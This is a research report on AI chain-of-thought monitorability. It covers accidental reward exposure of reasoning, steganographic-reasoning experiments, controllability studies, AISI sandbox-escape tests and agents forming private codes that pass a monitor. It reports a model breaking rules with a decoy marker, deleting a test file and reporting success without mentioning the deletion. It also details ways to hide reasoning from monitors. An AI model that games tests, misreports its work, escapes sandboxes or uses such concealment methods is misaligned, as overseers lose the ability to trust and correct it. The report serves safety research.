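Training software typically records each attempt, including the task, the reasoning, any commands and the final output. It should remove the reasoning before passing the record to the grader. If the software for one kind of task skips that step, the grader receives the full record, and training continues without any obvious sign of a problem. A frontier model trains on many kinds of task, each with its own grading code, so developers can make this mistake in many places.

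Showing a grader the reasoning doesn't always affect the score. A program that checks only the number on the last line gives the same reward whatever comes before it. But a language-model grader, or a preference model trained on people's judgements, may lower an attempt's score because of something in the reasoning, even without instructions to consider it. The share of attempts with exposed reasoning is therefore an upper limit on the share in which the mistake directly changed the reward.

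### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that a technical error had let the model's reasoning affect its reward in fewer than 0.01% of training attempts. All of these attempts involved a simulated user asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and a disproportionate number came late in training.

The card also describes a test for encoded reasoning. Researchers trained two versions of Opus 4.6's base model on 11,000 maths transcripts from Opus 4.6's training, one with the original reasoning and one with a paraphrase. The two versions performed about equally well on problems from a maths competition, so the details lost in the paraphrase had contributed little to performance. This is good evidence against a private code in maths. The test reveals little about whether the model leaves misbehaviour out of its reasoning, since it can do that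 in ordinary English.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. The reward code had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the RL attempts used to train Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected customers. Anthropic traced the exposure to operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths tasks. In some cases preference models had read the reasoning. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

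Anthropic repeated the paraphrase test on Mythos Preview and again found no sign of a code in maths. It also ran several tests of whether the model could keep a secret:

- In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without alerting a monitor. When it wrote long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models.
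- In a similar but non-public test, it did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting.
- When an investigator model tried to extract a password over a long conversation, Mythos Preview kept the secret less well than Opus 4.6 and about as well as Opus 4.5.

These results don't isolate the effect of the error. Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors, which could explain the rise on SHADE-Arena. Opus 4.6 had also been exposed to the error. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considered it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason without showing it.

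Anthropic's safety argument relied on a weaker claim, that if the model left important information out of its reasoning, it would lose the benefit of working through that information step by step in writing. This is reassuring about complicated schemes but less so about easy cheats. Anthropic still rated the overall risk very low, though it wrote that the errors it had found across its processes reflected a level of rigour that would not be enough for more capable models.

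Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was more critical in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which counted three incidents, including the earlier confusion over Opus 4. Redwood thought current models were not very dangerous and that Anthropic's case for their safety did not depend much on readable reasoning. But it worried that a company that accidentally lets reasoning affect the reward could also let other safety tests affect training, and then trust test results that had become meaningless. Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI soon disclosed that it had also graded reasoning by accident.

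### OpenAI's graders

OpenAI had built software to detect when training graded a model's reasoning. It ran the software on past training runs and found that it had graded the reasoning of some recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. The graders were language models that read a record of an attempt and gave it a score that fed into the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

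Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the tests OpenAI used to look for damage:

1. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that could not see it but had slightly different prompts.
2. It tracked its monitorability score, a measure of how well a monitor can read a model's behaviour from its reasoning, through the affected stages of training. The score stayed fairly constant.
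3. It reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
4. It ran experiments to see how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning, for example by making it sound more confident. All but one involved more graded samples than any of the released models had, and the amounts tested were not enough to change the properties studied.

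OpenAI concluded that the accident had probably done little damage. Redwood's reviewer, who had read an early draft and discussed it with OpenAI staff, mostly agreed. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have raised about deploying the models. The tests ruled out a large, easily measured effect, which had been a real possibility. The reviewer found the fourth test compelling for the properties it covered.

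The remaining concern was about rare but important remarks. The model might mention a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the attempts with exposed reasoning, and the grader might lower the score only in those. Training could then teach the model to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning and the monitorability score stayed the same. Such attempts would make up about 15 per million in the whole run. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed this kind of remark at perhaps 3%. OpenAI staff thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

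The comparison between graders also leaves room for a weak effect. If two graders that can't see the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because of their prompts, researchers could easily miss another 1% caused by the reasoning. An effect that small can still matter in a long training run. The score can be written as

*score = score without seeing the reasoning + ε × effect of seeing it*

where ε (epsilon) is the size of the effect. In REINFORCE, the extra push on the reasoning is then proportional to ε and adds up over attempts. *N* attempts with a weak effect should therefore change the reasoning about as much as ε × *N* attempts graded on their reasoning alone. Redwood Research assumed this relationship and knew of no strong evidence against it.

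The reviewer guessed that the whole run might have covered ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them came from exposed attempts and ε was 1%, the pressure would equal that of 1.5 billion tokens graded purely on reasoning. Roger's longest attempts to train a small maths model to reason illegibly used about a billion. OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't do this calculation properly.

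Even in the worrying scenario, the reviewer expected a model's reasoning to usually still reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out. The developer's main loss would be early evidence that the model had bad goals. OpenAI added important details after Redwood asked for them, but the reviewer thought the evidence would not convince someone who suspected the company of publishing selectively.

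### How easily an audit would find the mistake

Redwood thought Anthropic could have found its larger error with little effort. Someone who read 100 random examples of what the graders received, and knew to look for reasoning, would almost certainly have seen it. The table shows the chance that such a sample contains at least one attempt with exposed reasoning. It also includes Anthropic's August 2026 estimate, reported by the investor news site Webull, that reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of attempts for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

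| Model | Share of attempts exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, first error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% | At least 93% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | Over 99.9% |

Anthropic's new controls aim for less than 0.1%. At that rate a sample of 100 would usually miss the problem, so a developer would need a more systematic check. Redwood Research suggested taking recorded attempts, changing only the reasoning, and grading them again. If the score changes by more than its normal random variation, the grader is using the reasoning. Redwood guessed that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing it would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

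Even after the graders are fixed, a monitor's findings can still influence training. By August, Anthropic's internal monitoring covered its models' reasoning as well as their outputs. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi argued that using the results as anything more than a last-resort alarm would end up favouring obfuscation. Anthropic had acknowledged in April that its monitors' findings indirectly informed training. To limit the risk, it looked for the root cause of a problem and tested fixes on separate data, to keep the original monitor as an independent check.

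### Why the damage is hard to measure

The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, once with the reasoning exposed and once without. Training a frontier model twice is expensive, and OpenAI's rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant is the only such comparison in either company's inquiry. An older model is a poor substitute because it also differs in size, training data and ability.

Even with an unaffected twin, researchers would have to look for the right behavior. If the twin revealed a bad goal in one attempt in a thousand, they would need to read about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the exposed model never revealed that goal, it might have learned to hide it, or it might not have it. Without a twin for comparison, researchers would know only that the model had not revealed the goal.

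Held-back tests resolved a similar ambiguity in Zhou and Tao's coding experiments, but no equally simple test exists for a goal that a model has not yet acted on.

### Thoughts about graders that the text left out

Anthropic also looked for evidence inside Mythos Preview, using an activation verbalizer, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short written descriptions. In rare cases during training, the descriptions mentioned a grader when the model's text did not.

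One task prohibited macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway and began its script with an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True". The verbalizer described the variable as a marker meant for possible checkers and as a trick to hide intent.

In the other, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions of a possible grader appeared on about 10% of the tokens, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". According to the prompt, most of the reward came from passing the tests, but the model's text never mentioned grading.

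These cases suggest a gap between what the model was processing and what it wrote. In the second case, however, another tool that looks for known patterns in the model's internal activity detected signs of deliberate rule-breaking but nothing specific to graders, which Anthropic suspects is a shortcoming of that tool. The researchers also did not test whether the hidden thoughts influenced what the model did.

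The cases also don't show that accidental grading caused the gap. Researchers have no unexposed version of Mythos Preview for comparison, and earlier models also left important considerations out of their reasoning. The first task resembles the office and computer work in which reasoning leaked, while the second is ordinary programming, which was not one of the areas Anthropic named. Accidental grading could still have contributed to the gap in the second task, because hiding learned on some tasks can spread to others, as the experiments with multiple-choice questions showed.

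### How a later model could inherit the habit

Before RL begins, developers often train a new model to imitate reasoning written by an older one. This makes the new model more likely to leave out whatever the examples leave out. If the older model learned to take shortcuts without mentioning them, the new model can pick up the habit from the older model's transcripts, even if nobody ever grades the new model's reasoning.

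Anthropic's models have a long chain of such ancestors. Opus 4.6's training started from reasoning written largely by Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview also learned early on from older models' transcripts, and Anthropic notes that the chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

Filtering the training examples can add to the effect. Anthropic reports that filters with access to the reasoning screened some of the transcripts used for Mythos Preview. Suppose an older model mentions its shortcut in half of the attempts where it takes one, and a filter removes 80% of the attempts that mention it. Only about 17% of the remaining shortcut attempts mention the shortcut, so a model that imitates them will start out less open than the older model was.

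There is little direct evidence that this has happened. On SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.6 mentioned its secret task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic suggested that reused reasoning might be partly responsible for both models' ability to leave such tasks out of their reasoning, along with their tendency to write reasoning-like text in their answers. Anthropic did not test this, and the larger grading error it disclosed later is another possible cause.

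Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, and that accidental grading was not the main reason. He thought feedback spillover was probably more important and that inherited reasoning might also contribute. He also thought such training mostly makes a model less inclined to write down thoughts it doesn't need to write, without making it much better at hard reasoning in secret. Redwood Research thought spillover and inheritance could easily matter more for OpenAI's models, too, than the small share of graded attempts.

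The mistake would be harder to undo if new models inherited its effects, because a developer could fix every grader and still start training the next model on affected text. A reader of Redwood's review thought that imitating this text would probably matter little if it happened before RL, since the model could still change how it reasons. But a KL penalty would keep the model close to its inherited habits.

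## How hard it is to reason in hidden form

Leaving an easy cheat out of the reasoning takes little skill, but a model that hides a difficult plan still has to work it out somewhere. Three abilities could help, and discussions of hidden reasoning often run them together:

- solving a problem silently, without writing the steps
- controlling what the written steps say, for example by keeping a topic out of them
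- computing inside text that appears to be about something else, which is steganographic reasoning

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. A model that can solve a problem silently does not need a code, and one that can keep a topic out of its reasoning may still fail at problems that require written thought about that topic. During 2026, frontier models became much better at working silently and somewhat better at controlling their text, but steganographic reasoning was still hard to learn, even when researchers taught it.

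### Three behaviours and three ways to teach them

RL against monitors had already produced hidden messages and encoded reasoning, which suggested that steganographic reasoning might follow. In September 2026, Schulz and colleagues compared how easily models learn hidden messaging, encoded reasoning and steganographic reasoning. If a model can hide a plan inside innocent-looking text, safety arguments like Anthropic's for Opus 4 fail, because they treat the lack of a written plan as reassuring.

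In the full version of the test, a model answered an ordinary request while solving a hidden problem step by step. It had a rule for recording each intermediate result in features of the answer that readers would normally ignore. Each of the two simpler behaviours came from leaving out one part of the test.

| Behaviour | Writes an ordinary answer | Solves the hidden problem |
|---|---|---|
| Steganographic messaging | Yes | No, the prompt supplies the values to hide |
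| Encoded reasoning | No, it writes only an obvious code | Yes |
| Steganographic reasoning | Yes | Yes |

The researchers turned off the chain of thought and had the models do all of this in their answers, because models have limited control over their chains of thought and a failure there might have reflected only that limit. The results therefore measure whether a model can learn the skill at all, but not whether it would use the skill in its own reasoning.

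One hidden problem was to track the remainder of a running total after dividing it by 2 or 3. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used what it had written, because a transformer can add many numbers in parallel inside the network. The other problem was a shell game, in which a ball sits under one of five cups and a series of moves rearranges the cups. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a network with a fixed number of layers can follow the ball for only a limited number of moves before it has to write down where the ball is.

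The researchers taught the behaviours in three ways:

1. In-context learning: they described the code in the prompt and gave a few worked examples. They tried this on eight models, most of them at the frontier.
2. Reinforcement learning: they trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, rewarding it for each hidden value it recorded correctly. A monitor rated how suspicious the answer looked from 1 to 10. A rating of 1 left the reward intact, and a rating of 10 cut it to a tenth.
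3. Supervised fine-tuning: they trained six models, with 30 billion to 975 billion parameters, on answers in which a program had already inserted the correct code.

They also had models solve the hidden problem either immediately or after reasoning in plain text. The immediate answers are the more important baseline, because if a model does no better with hidden reasoning, the hidden text has contributed nothing. The plain-text results give an upper limit on performance.

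The monitor, GPT-5-mini, did not have the rule for each code and rated most of the codes as no more suspicious than normal text. A monitor with the rule could have read the hidden values directly.

### Ordinary cover text

Several models could hide a supplied message accurately without looking suspicious when the prompt included examples. Gemini 3.5 Flash recorded 87% of the values correctly with one code, with an average suspicion score of 1.2. When the models also had to compute the values, they could be accurate or inconspicuous, but almost never both.

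The models usually recorded the first few values correctly but did no better than chance on the rest. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first values silently and then wrote them into the text, which is hidden messaging rather than hidden reasoning. On the shell game, no model did better with steganographic reasoning than when it answered immediately. Showing GPT-5.5 more examples, up to the maximum of five, did not improve its results.

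RL produced the same pattern. On a hidden problem with five steps, the Qwen model learned encoded reasoning almost at once and messaging within about 100 training steps, and it became nearly perfect at both. After 760 training steps, its steganographic reasoning had stalled at 69% encoding accuracy, the share of hidden values the researchers could correctly decode.

That figure overstates how well the model did, because each value was either 0 or 1 and guessing would get half of them right. A model that recorded two values correctly and guessed the other three would average 70%. This is roughly what happened, since the first value was always right and accuracy was near chance from the third onwards. The monitor's penalty doesn't explain the failure, because it also applied to messaging.

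The researchers' code might have been a bad fit for the model, so they also let it design its own. The model then reached 98% on encoded reasoning within 100 steps and 99% on messaging within 140, but stayed between 54% and 59% on steganographic reasoning.

A model trained on supervised examples doesn't have to find the right behaviour by chance, as it must under RL. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to reach 95% encoding accuracy. No model needed more than 200 steps for encoded reasoning.

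| Model (parameters) | Running total, messaging | Running total, steganographic reasoning | Shell game, messaging | Shell game, steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning (30 billion) | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 |
| Qwen3.6 (35 billion) | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion) | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss (120 billion) | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
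| Inkling-Small (276 billion) | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Inkling (975 billion) | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Steganographic reasoning succeeded in six of the eleven cases and took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Two of the failures are weak evidence because the researchers stopped the runs, Qwen's on the shell game and Inkling's only one, after just twice as many steps as messaging had taken. Qwen had needed 20 times as many to succeed on the running total.

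Qwen's success with the running total also came suddenly. Until step 4,300 it never got all nine values in a sequence right, and by about step 9,500 it still did so less than 10% of the time. Some 900 steps later the rate was above 90%. Part of this jump comes from counting only fully correct sequences, since a model that gets each value right 80% of the time would get all nine right only about 13% of the time. Still, a developer who tested only whether the model could get all nine right would have had little warning.

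Schulz and colleagues suspect that reasoning in hidden form is hard because the model has to do so much in a single forward pass. It must read its last hidden value, work out the next one, encode it and continue the ordinary answer. It doesn't have to do the calculation when it only sends a message, or continue an ordinary answer when it only does encoded reasoning. The experiments weren't designed to test this explanation, but the results with an easier cover fit it.

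### A cover task full of arbitrary choices

The aim of the knapsack problem is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. The researchers asked models to try a series of random packings and report the best one. Which packings a model tried hardly mattered, so it could use those choices to record hidden values without making its answer worse.

GPT-5.5 managed to reason in hidden form when given a description and eight examples. The hidden problem was to track a single 0 or 1 through 24 instructions, each of which either changed it or left it alone. GPT-5.5 gave the right final value 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered immediately and 50% for guessing. The other eight models tested all fell to chance, most within the first few values.

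RL also worked. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned a nine-step version within about 20 training steps, and its answers looked less suspicious as training continued.

That run rewarded every correct hidden value, which no developer would do in practice. The researchers therefore repeated it, rewarding only the final value and still reducing the reward based on the monitor's rating. The same Qwen model stayed near chance for all 40 steps. A much larger one, with 397 billion parameters, gave the correct final value every time by step 30. Its encoding accuracy rose to 100%, although the encoding itself was not rewarded.

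This is the most worrying result in the study, because ordinary training also rewards final answers. But the prompt had described the code, so the model did not invent it or decide on its own to use one. It learned to carry out the code correctly without being directly rewarded for doing so. Its answers were also fairly conspicuous. Their average suspicion rating was 5.2, and it fell to about 4 by the end, still above the cutoff of 3 for covert text. Suspicion was still falling when training stopped, so the answers might have become covert in a longer run. The penalty was also lighter here, with the worst rating removing half the reward instead of nine-tenths.

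Schulz and colleagues think the knapsack task is easier because a random packing requires no thought, which leaves the model free to work on the hidden problem. Real agents also make many choices that hardly matter, such as variable names in a program. The researchers recommend that monitors pay particular attention to such choices.

The results for ordinary text are reassuring about present models. The researchers told or trained the models to hide their reasoning, and the problems were much simpler than planning an escape from a developer's control, for example. The main gap in the evidence is that they tested frontier models only with prompts, the weakest of the three methods. In each setting, only the more capable model learned to hide its reasoning.

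### Whether the models used the hidden text

A model might compute each value silently and write it into the text afterwards, so that the text is only a record. To test this, Schulz and colleagues changed one hidden value in a model's own text, let the model continue, and checked whether the later values followed from the false one. This is the same idea as planting a wrong letter in the coin-flip experiments.

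In the two successful knapsack runs under RL, 84% and 71% of the later values followed the error. For Qwen's supervised run on the running total, it depended on where the error was:

| Position of the planted error | Later values that followed it |
|---|---|
| First value | 2.5% |
| Second value | 8% |
| Third value | 19% |
| Fourth value | 45% |
| Fifth value or later | 80% to 95% |

So this model could silently recompute the total over about three or four steps, but after that it relied on its hidden text. The failed runs also never got past the first few values, which suggests that they were limited to what the model could do silently.

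Results for other models were less clear. On the running total, Nemotron-3-Super returned to the correct values 43% of the time and followed the error 28% of the time, and the rest matched neither. Schulz and colleagues call the evidence good but not conclusive, partly because a planted error puts the model in a situation that never came up in training.

They did not apply this test to GPT-5.5. The evidence for that model is the large gap between 92% and 46%. But GPT-5.5 also wrote much more text when it solved the knapsack problem than when it answered immediately, so some of the gain could in principle have come from extra room to compute silently. The perfect record of all 24 values makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

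Smaller gains are weaker evidence of hidden reasoning. In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 solved a similar problem about 75.5% of the time when asked to use a subtle code, compared with 72.1% without one. Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven models of similar ability and saw a gain in two. But the instructions for the codes also restated the hidden problem, which the baseline prompt did not. Adding only that restatement to the baseline raised accuracy by roughly 4 to 8 points in six of the seven models.

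After this correction, one of the two codes had no benefit. The other still raised two models' scores by about 4 and 5 points, but neither model had written the correct hidden values into its text. In the case the researchers checked, extra room to write did not explain the gain. They suspect the instruction prompted the models to work through the problem step by step without using the code.

### Control over what the reasoning says

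Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability is how well a model can shape its reasoning text on instruction. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were very bad at this. The researchers added an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords or write only in lower case, to more than 13,000 problems from existing benchmarks. Across 13 models, the rate of following the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but continued to do so.

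Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. The researchers also used software to search for prompts that would improve control, but the improvements mostly disappeared when the models received new kinds of instruction.

Larger models had somewhat more control, and models had less control when they reasoned for longer. In one small open-weight model, OLMo-3-7B, RL on maths problems cut its control score to less than a tenth of what it had been. These declines were encouraging because longer reasoning and more RL were two of the main ways developers were improving their models.

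But the test measures how well a model obeys an instruction, not what it would do if it had its own motive to hide something. OpenAI notes that direct pressure on the reasoning could reduce monitorability even if controllability stays low. The coin-flip models, for example, stopped writing "Heads" without any instruction to avoid it.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found, more worryingly, that RL and training on text generated by other models can both increase controllability. This need not contradict the earlier result for RL, which came from one small model trained on maths, because the effect may depend on the tasks the model is trained on. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* similarly found that whether early RL makes reasoning easier to monitor depends strongly on the training data, including its variety.

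The result for model-generated text adds to the concern about training new models on their predecessors' reasoning. Besides passing on a habit of leaving things out, such training may make a new model better at choosing what to leave out.

Before several frontier models were released, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well they could follow instructions to leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, AISI found in December that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often models omit content from their reasoning in real use.

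### Models that need to write less

A chain of thought can become less informative even if no monitor ever affects the reward. A model that can solve a problem silently no longer has to write out the steps, which leaves a monitor less to read.

AISI estimated how hard a maths problem each model could solve without written working, measuring difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. The highest figure among the models it had previously tested was about 6 minutes, compared with about 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

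Both figures are rough estimates of difficulty, and skill at doing maths without writing out the steps may not carry over fully to planning sabotage. But the increase weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument that a long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through the text. An ordinary transformer still has a limit on how many serial steps it can take without writing any down, but that limit now seems considerably higher than it did.

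OpenAI's November study traces some of the increase to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Researchers measure success at this stage by perplexity:

*perplexity = e^(−average log probability given to the token that actually comes next)*

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and improving that probability to 1/4 lowers its perplexity to 4. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at reasoning without a chain of thought. In December, in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that the two are strongly correlated and asked all frontier developers to publish their figures.

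A correlation can't isolate the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to have trained on more data. The exact cause hardly matters for oversight if these changes happen together. Pretraining directly reduces perplexity, so a developer could exclude every monitor from the reward and still produce a model that shows less of its reasoning.

A change of architecture can also let a model do more reasoning without writing it down. In September 2026, Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* described reports that Astra used recurrent depth, which means running information through the same layers several times before writing a token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said the coverage had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of the technique.

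Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way for companies to report this kind of information so that outsiders don't have to guess. It adapts a concept from Google DeepMind to measure roughly how much serial reasoning an architecture allows without words. For example, running a block of 50 layers four times gives about as many consecutive steps as 200 ordinary layers.

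One participant in the forum discussion *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent…* conceded that, by that measure, looping is no worse than building a deeper network, but was still more worried about looping because it makes depth cheaper. A deeper ordinary network is slower and more expensive to pretrain, and its depth is then fixed. With looping, a developer can train with only a few loops and try more later.

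According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI attributed Astra's lower monitorability to greater capability and ruled out the architecture and direct pressure on the reasoning as causes. The commentary raises another possible cause. Pretraining data may now contain many descriptions of AI companies monitoring chains of thought, and a model could have learned from these that someone reads its reasoning.

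In December 2025, OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor and that RL did not materially reduce monitorability. It measured monitorability by multiplying the share of bad behaviour that the monitor caught by the share of good behaviour that it correctly cleared, so a monitor that caught 80% and cleared 90% would score 0.72. The finding meant that a developer could improve oversight by letting a model think for longer. This is less useful when a model needs less written reasoning, and developers also want shorter reasoning because every token costs money. In their work on restoring monitorability, Anwar and colleagues treat such compression as a cause of declining monitorability separate from training against a monitor.

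### What AISI found in tests of agents

AISI had expected some of this. Its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. The December follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

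If an agent's reasoning reveals less, developers have to rely more on watching what it does. AISI tested this by asking models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the least secure version, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs. A newer model codenamed DERWENT, whose developer AISI did not name, did so in 32%.

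The 45% figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

Some models also seemed to consider that they might be observed. In one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. Writing less is a much easier way to reveal less than composing a hidden calculation, and on problems that a model can solve silently, it may barely reduce the model's performance.

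AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still describes monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it does harm. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute considers them most useful for misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

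## 2026: hidden signals and coordination between separate agents

Schulz and colleagues found that passing a hidden message is easier than reasoning in hidden form, because the sender already knows what it wants to convey. But the message is useless unless another agent can read it. In the 2024 studies by Motwani and colleagues and by Mathew and colleagues, models had a ready-made code or some form of optimisation. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, September 2026) examined whether two agents could develop a private code just by working together, without a ready-made code or optimisation. Two months earlier, about 1,200 OpenAI agents had coordinated, mostly without hiding what they wrote.

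### Four sentences and one bit of feedback

The basic experiment is a repeated game for two agents. In each round, the sender sees a secret value from 0 to 3 and picks one of four summaries of a short inspection report. The summaries all mean the same thing, and their order on the list changes every round. The receiver reads the chosen summary and guesses the value. Both agents then learn only whether the guess was right, so after a wrong guess the receiver isn't told the value and the sender isn't told the guess.

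Nobody had trained the models to do this, and their weights and instructions stayed fixed, so each agent could learn only from its own record of earlier rounds. The agents were given no code or example of one, and had no way to discuss one. The sender was told to keep the value confidential, and both agents were told to maximise the team's score but not what earned points.

After 24 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the most capable model in the study, were right 95% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Six of the nine pairings of models did better than chance. Success also depended on which model took which role. Sol learned to read the choices of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, but when the two swapped roles, Sonnet made the same guess on every final check.

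The agents learned from the feedback, not just from seeing more messages. The researchers took Sol games that had run for eight rounds, with accuracy at 54%, and continued each one with and without feedback. Accuracy rose to 88% with feedback but only to 58% without it. Accuracy also depended on both agents' memories. The same 20 games reached 95% when both agents kept their histories throughout. In matched versions, accuracy was 39% when the researchers cleared the sender's history and 25% when they cleared the receiver's.

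### Measuring agreement

Dineen and colleagues measure how well two agents understand each other with a quantity they call *J*. It is the pair's expected accuracy on a new secret value, with both histories held fixed:

*J = (1/K) × the sum, over every state s and message m, of p(sender picks m | s) × p(receiver guesses s | m)*

Here *K* is the number of possible secret values, or states. For example, in a case with two states and two messages, a sender might have these tendencies.

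| Secret | Picks message 1 | Picks message 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| State 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A matching receiver takes message 1 to mean state 1 and message 2 to mean state 2. It is right 90% of the time in state 1 and 80% of the time in state 2, so *J* is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. A receiver that reverses these meanings is right only when the sender sends the less likely message for the state, so *J* is (0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.15. A receiver that guesses at random scores 0.5.

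A second quantity, *V*, is the accuracy of an ideal receiver that knows the sender's habits. The sender behaves identically in all three cases, so *V* is 0.85 in each. *J* can never exceed *V* but can be far below it, so a pair with a low *J* may already be leaking the secret to anyone who works out how the sender writes.

There was some sign of this in games where Sonnet was the sender and Sol the receiver. The researchers worked out what each sentence meant at the end of a game, then used those meanings to decode the messages from round four. Their decoding was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the receiver's in that round. The senders had begun to use different sentences for different values before the receivers could reliably tell what they meant.

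### Updates that a monitor approved

The second experiment is closer to real work. The sender belongs to a security company, and the receiver belongs to its customer. One of the customer's four network connections is malicious, and only the sender knows which. The sender writes a one-sentence summary of a public incident report. The report is the same every time and contains nothing about the connections. The receiver then picks a connection to block, and the team scores a point if it picks the malicious one. The sender is told to keep the identity of the malicious connection confidential and to include only what the report supports.

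A monitor, also GPT-5.6 Sol, read each summary before delivery. It received the report and that summary, but not the secret or earlier messages. Its instructions were to block disclosures, codes and unsupported claims.

Five models each played the sender in ten 60-round games, always with Sol as the receiver. The table shows average accuracy at the end. For the second column, the researchers replaced the sender's message with a standard sentence. For the third, they kept the message but erased the receiver's history.

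| Sender | Accuracy | Standard sentence | Receiver without history | Messages approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 27.5% | 26.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 20.6% | 26.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 21.2% | 20.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 25.6% | 30.6% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 80.0% |

In the top row, the receiver made 158 correct decisions out of 160, and the monitor approved every message. The same messages barely helped a receiver that had never dealt with the sender. When the researchers swapped in an update written for a different finding, the receiver followed it in all 160 decisions, so the wording carried the hidden information. With only the last eight rounds of history, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

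The differences in wording could be very small. In one game, updates about two of the findings differed mainly in how they said that the assigned team was still working. A careful human reader who saw one of these sentences would have no reason to object to it. The monitor was limited by what it could see, because the pattern appears only when several messages are compared with the secrets behind them.

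However, 92 of the 320 final messages from Sol and Terra added claims to the report or spelled out the answer in initial letters. When the researchers excluded these, the receiver was right on 220 of the remaining 228 messages with its history and on 63 without it. So the main result doesn't depend on messages that a stricter monitor should have caught.

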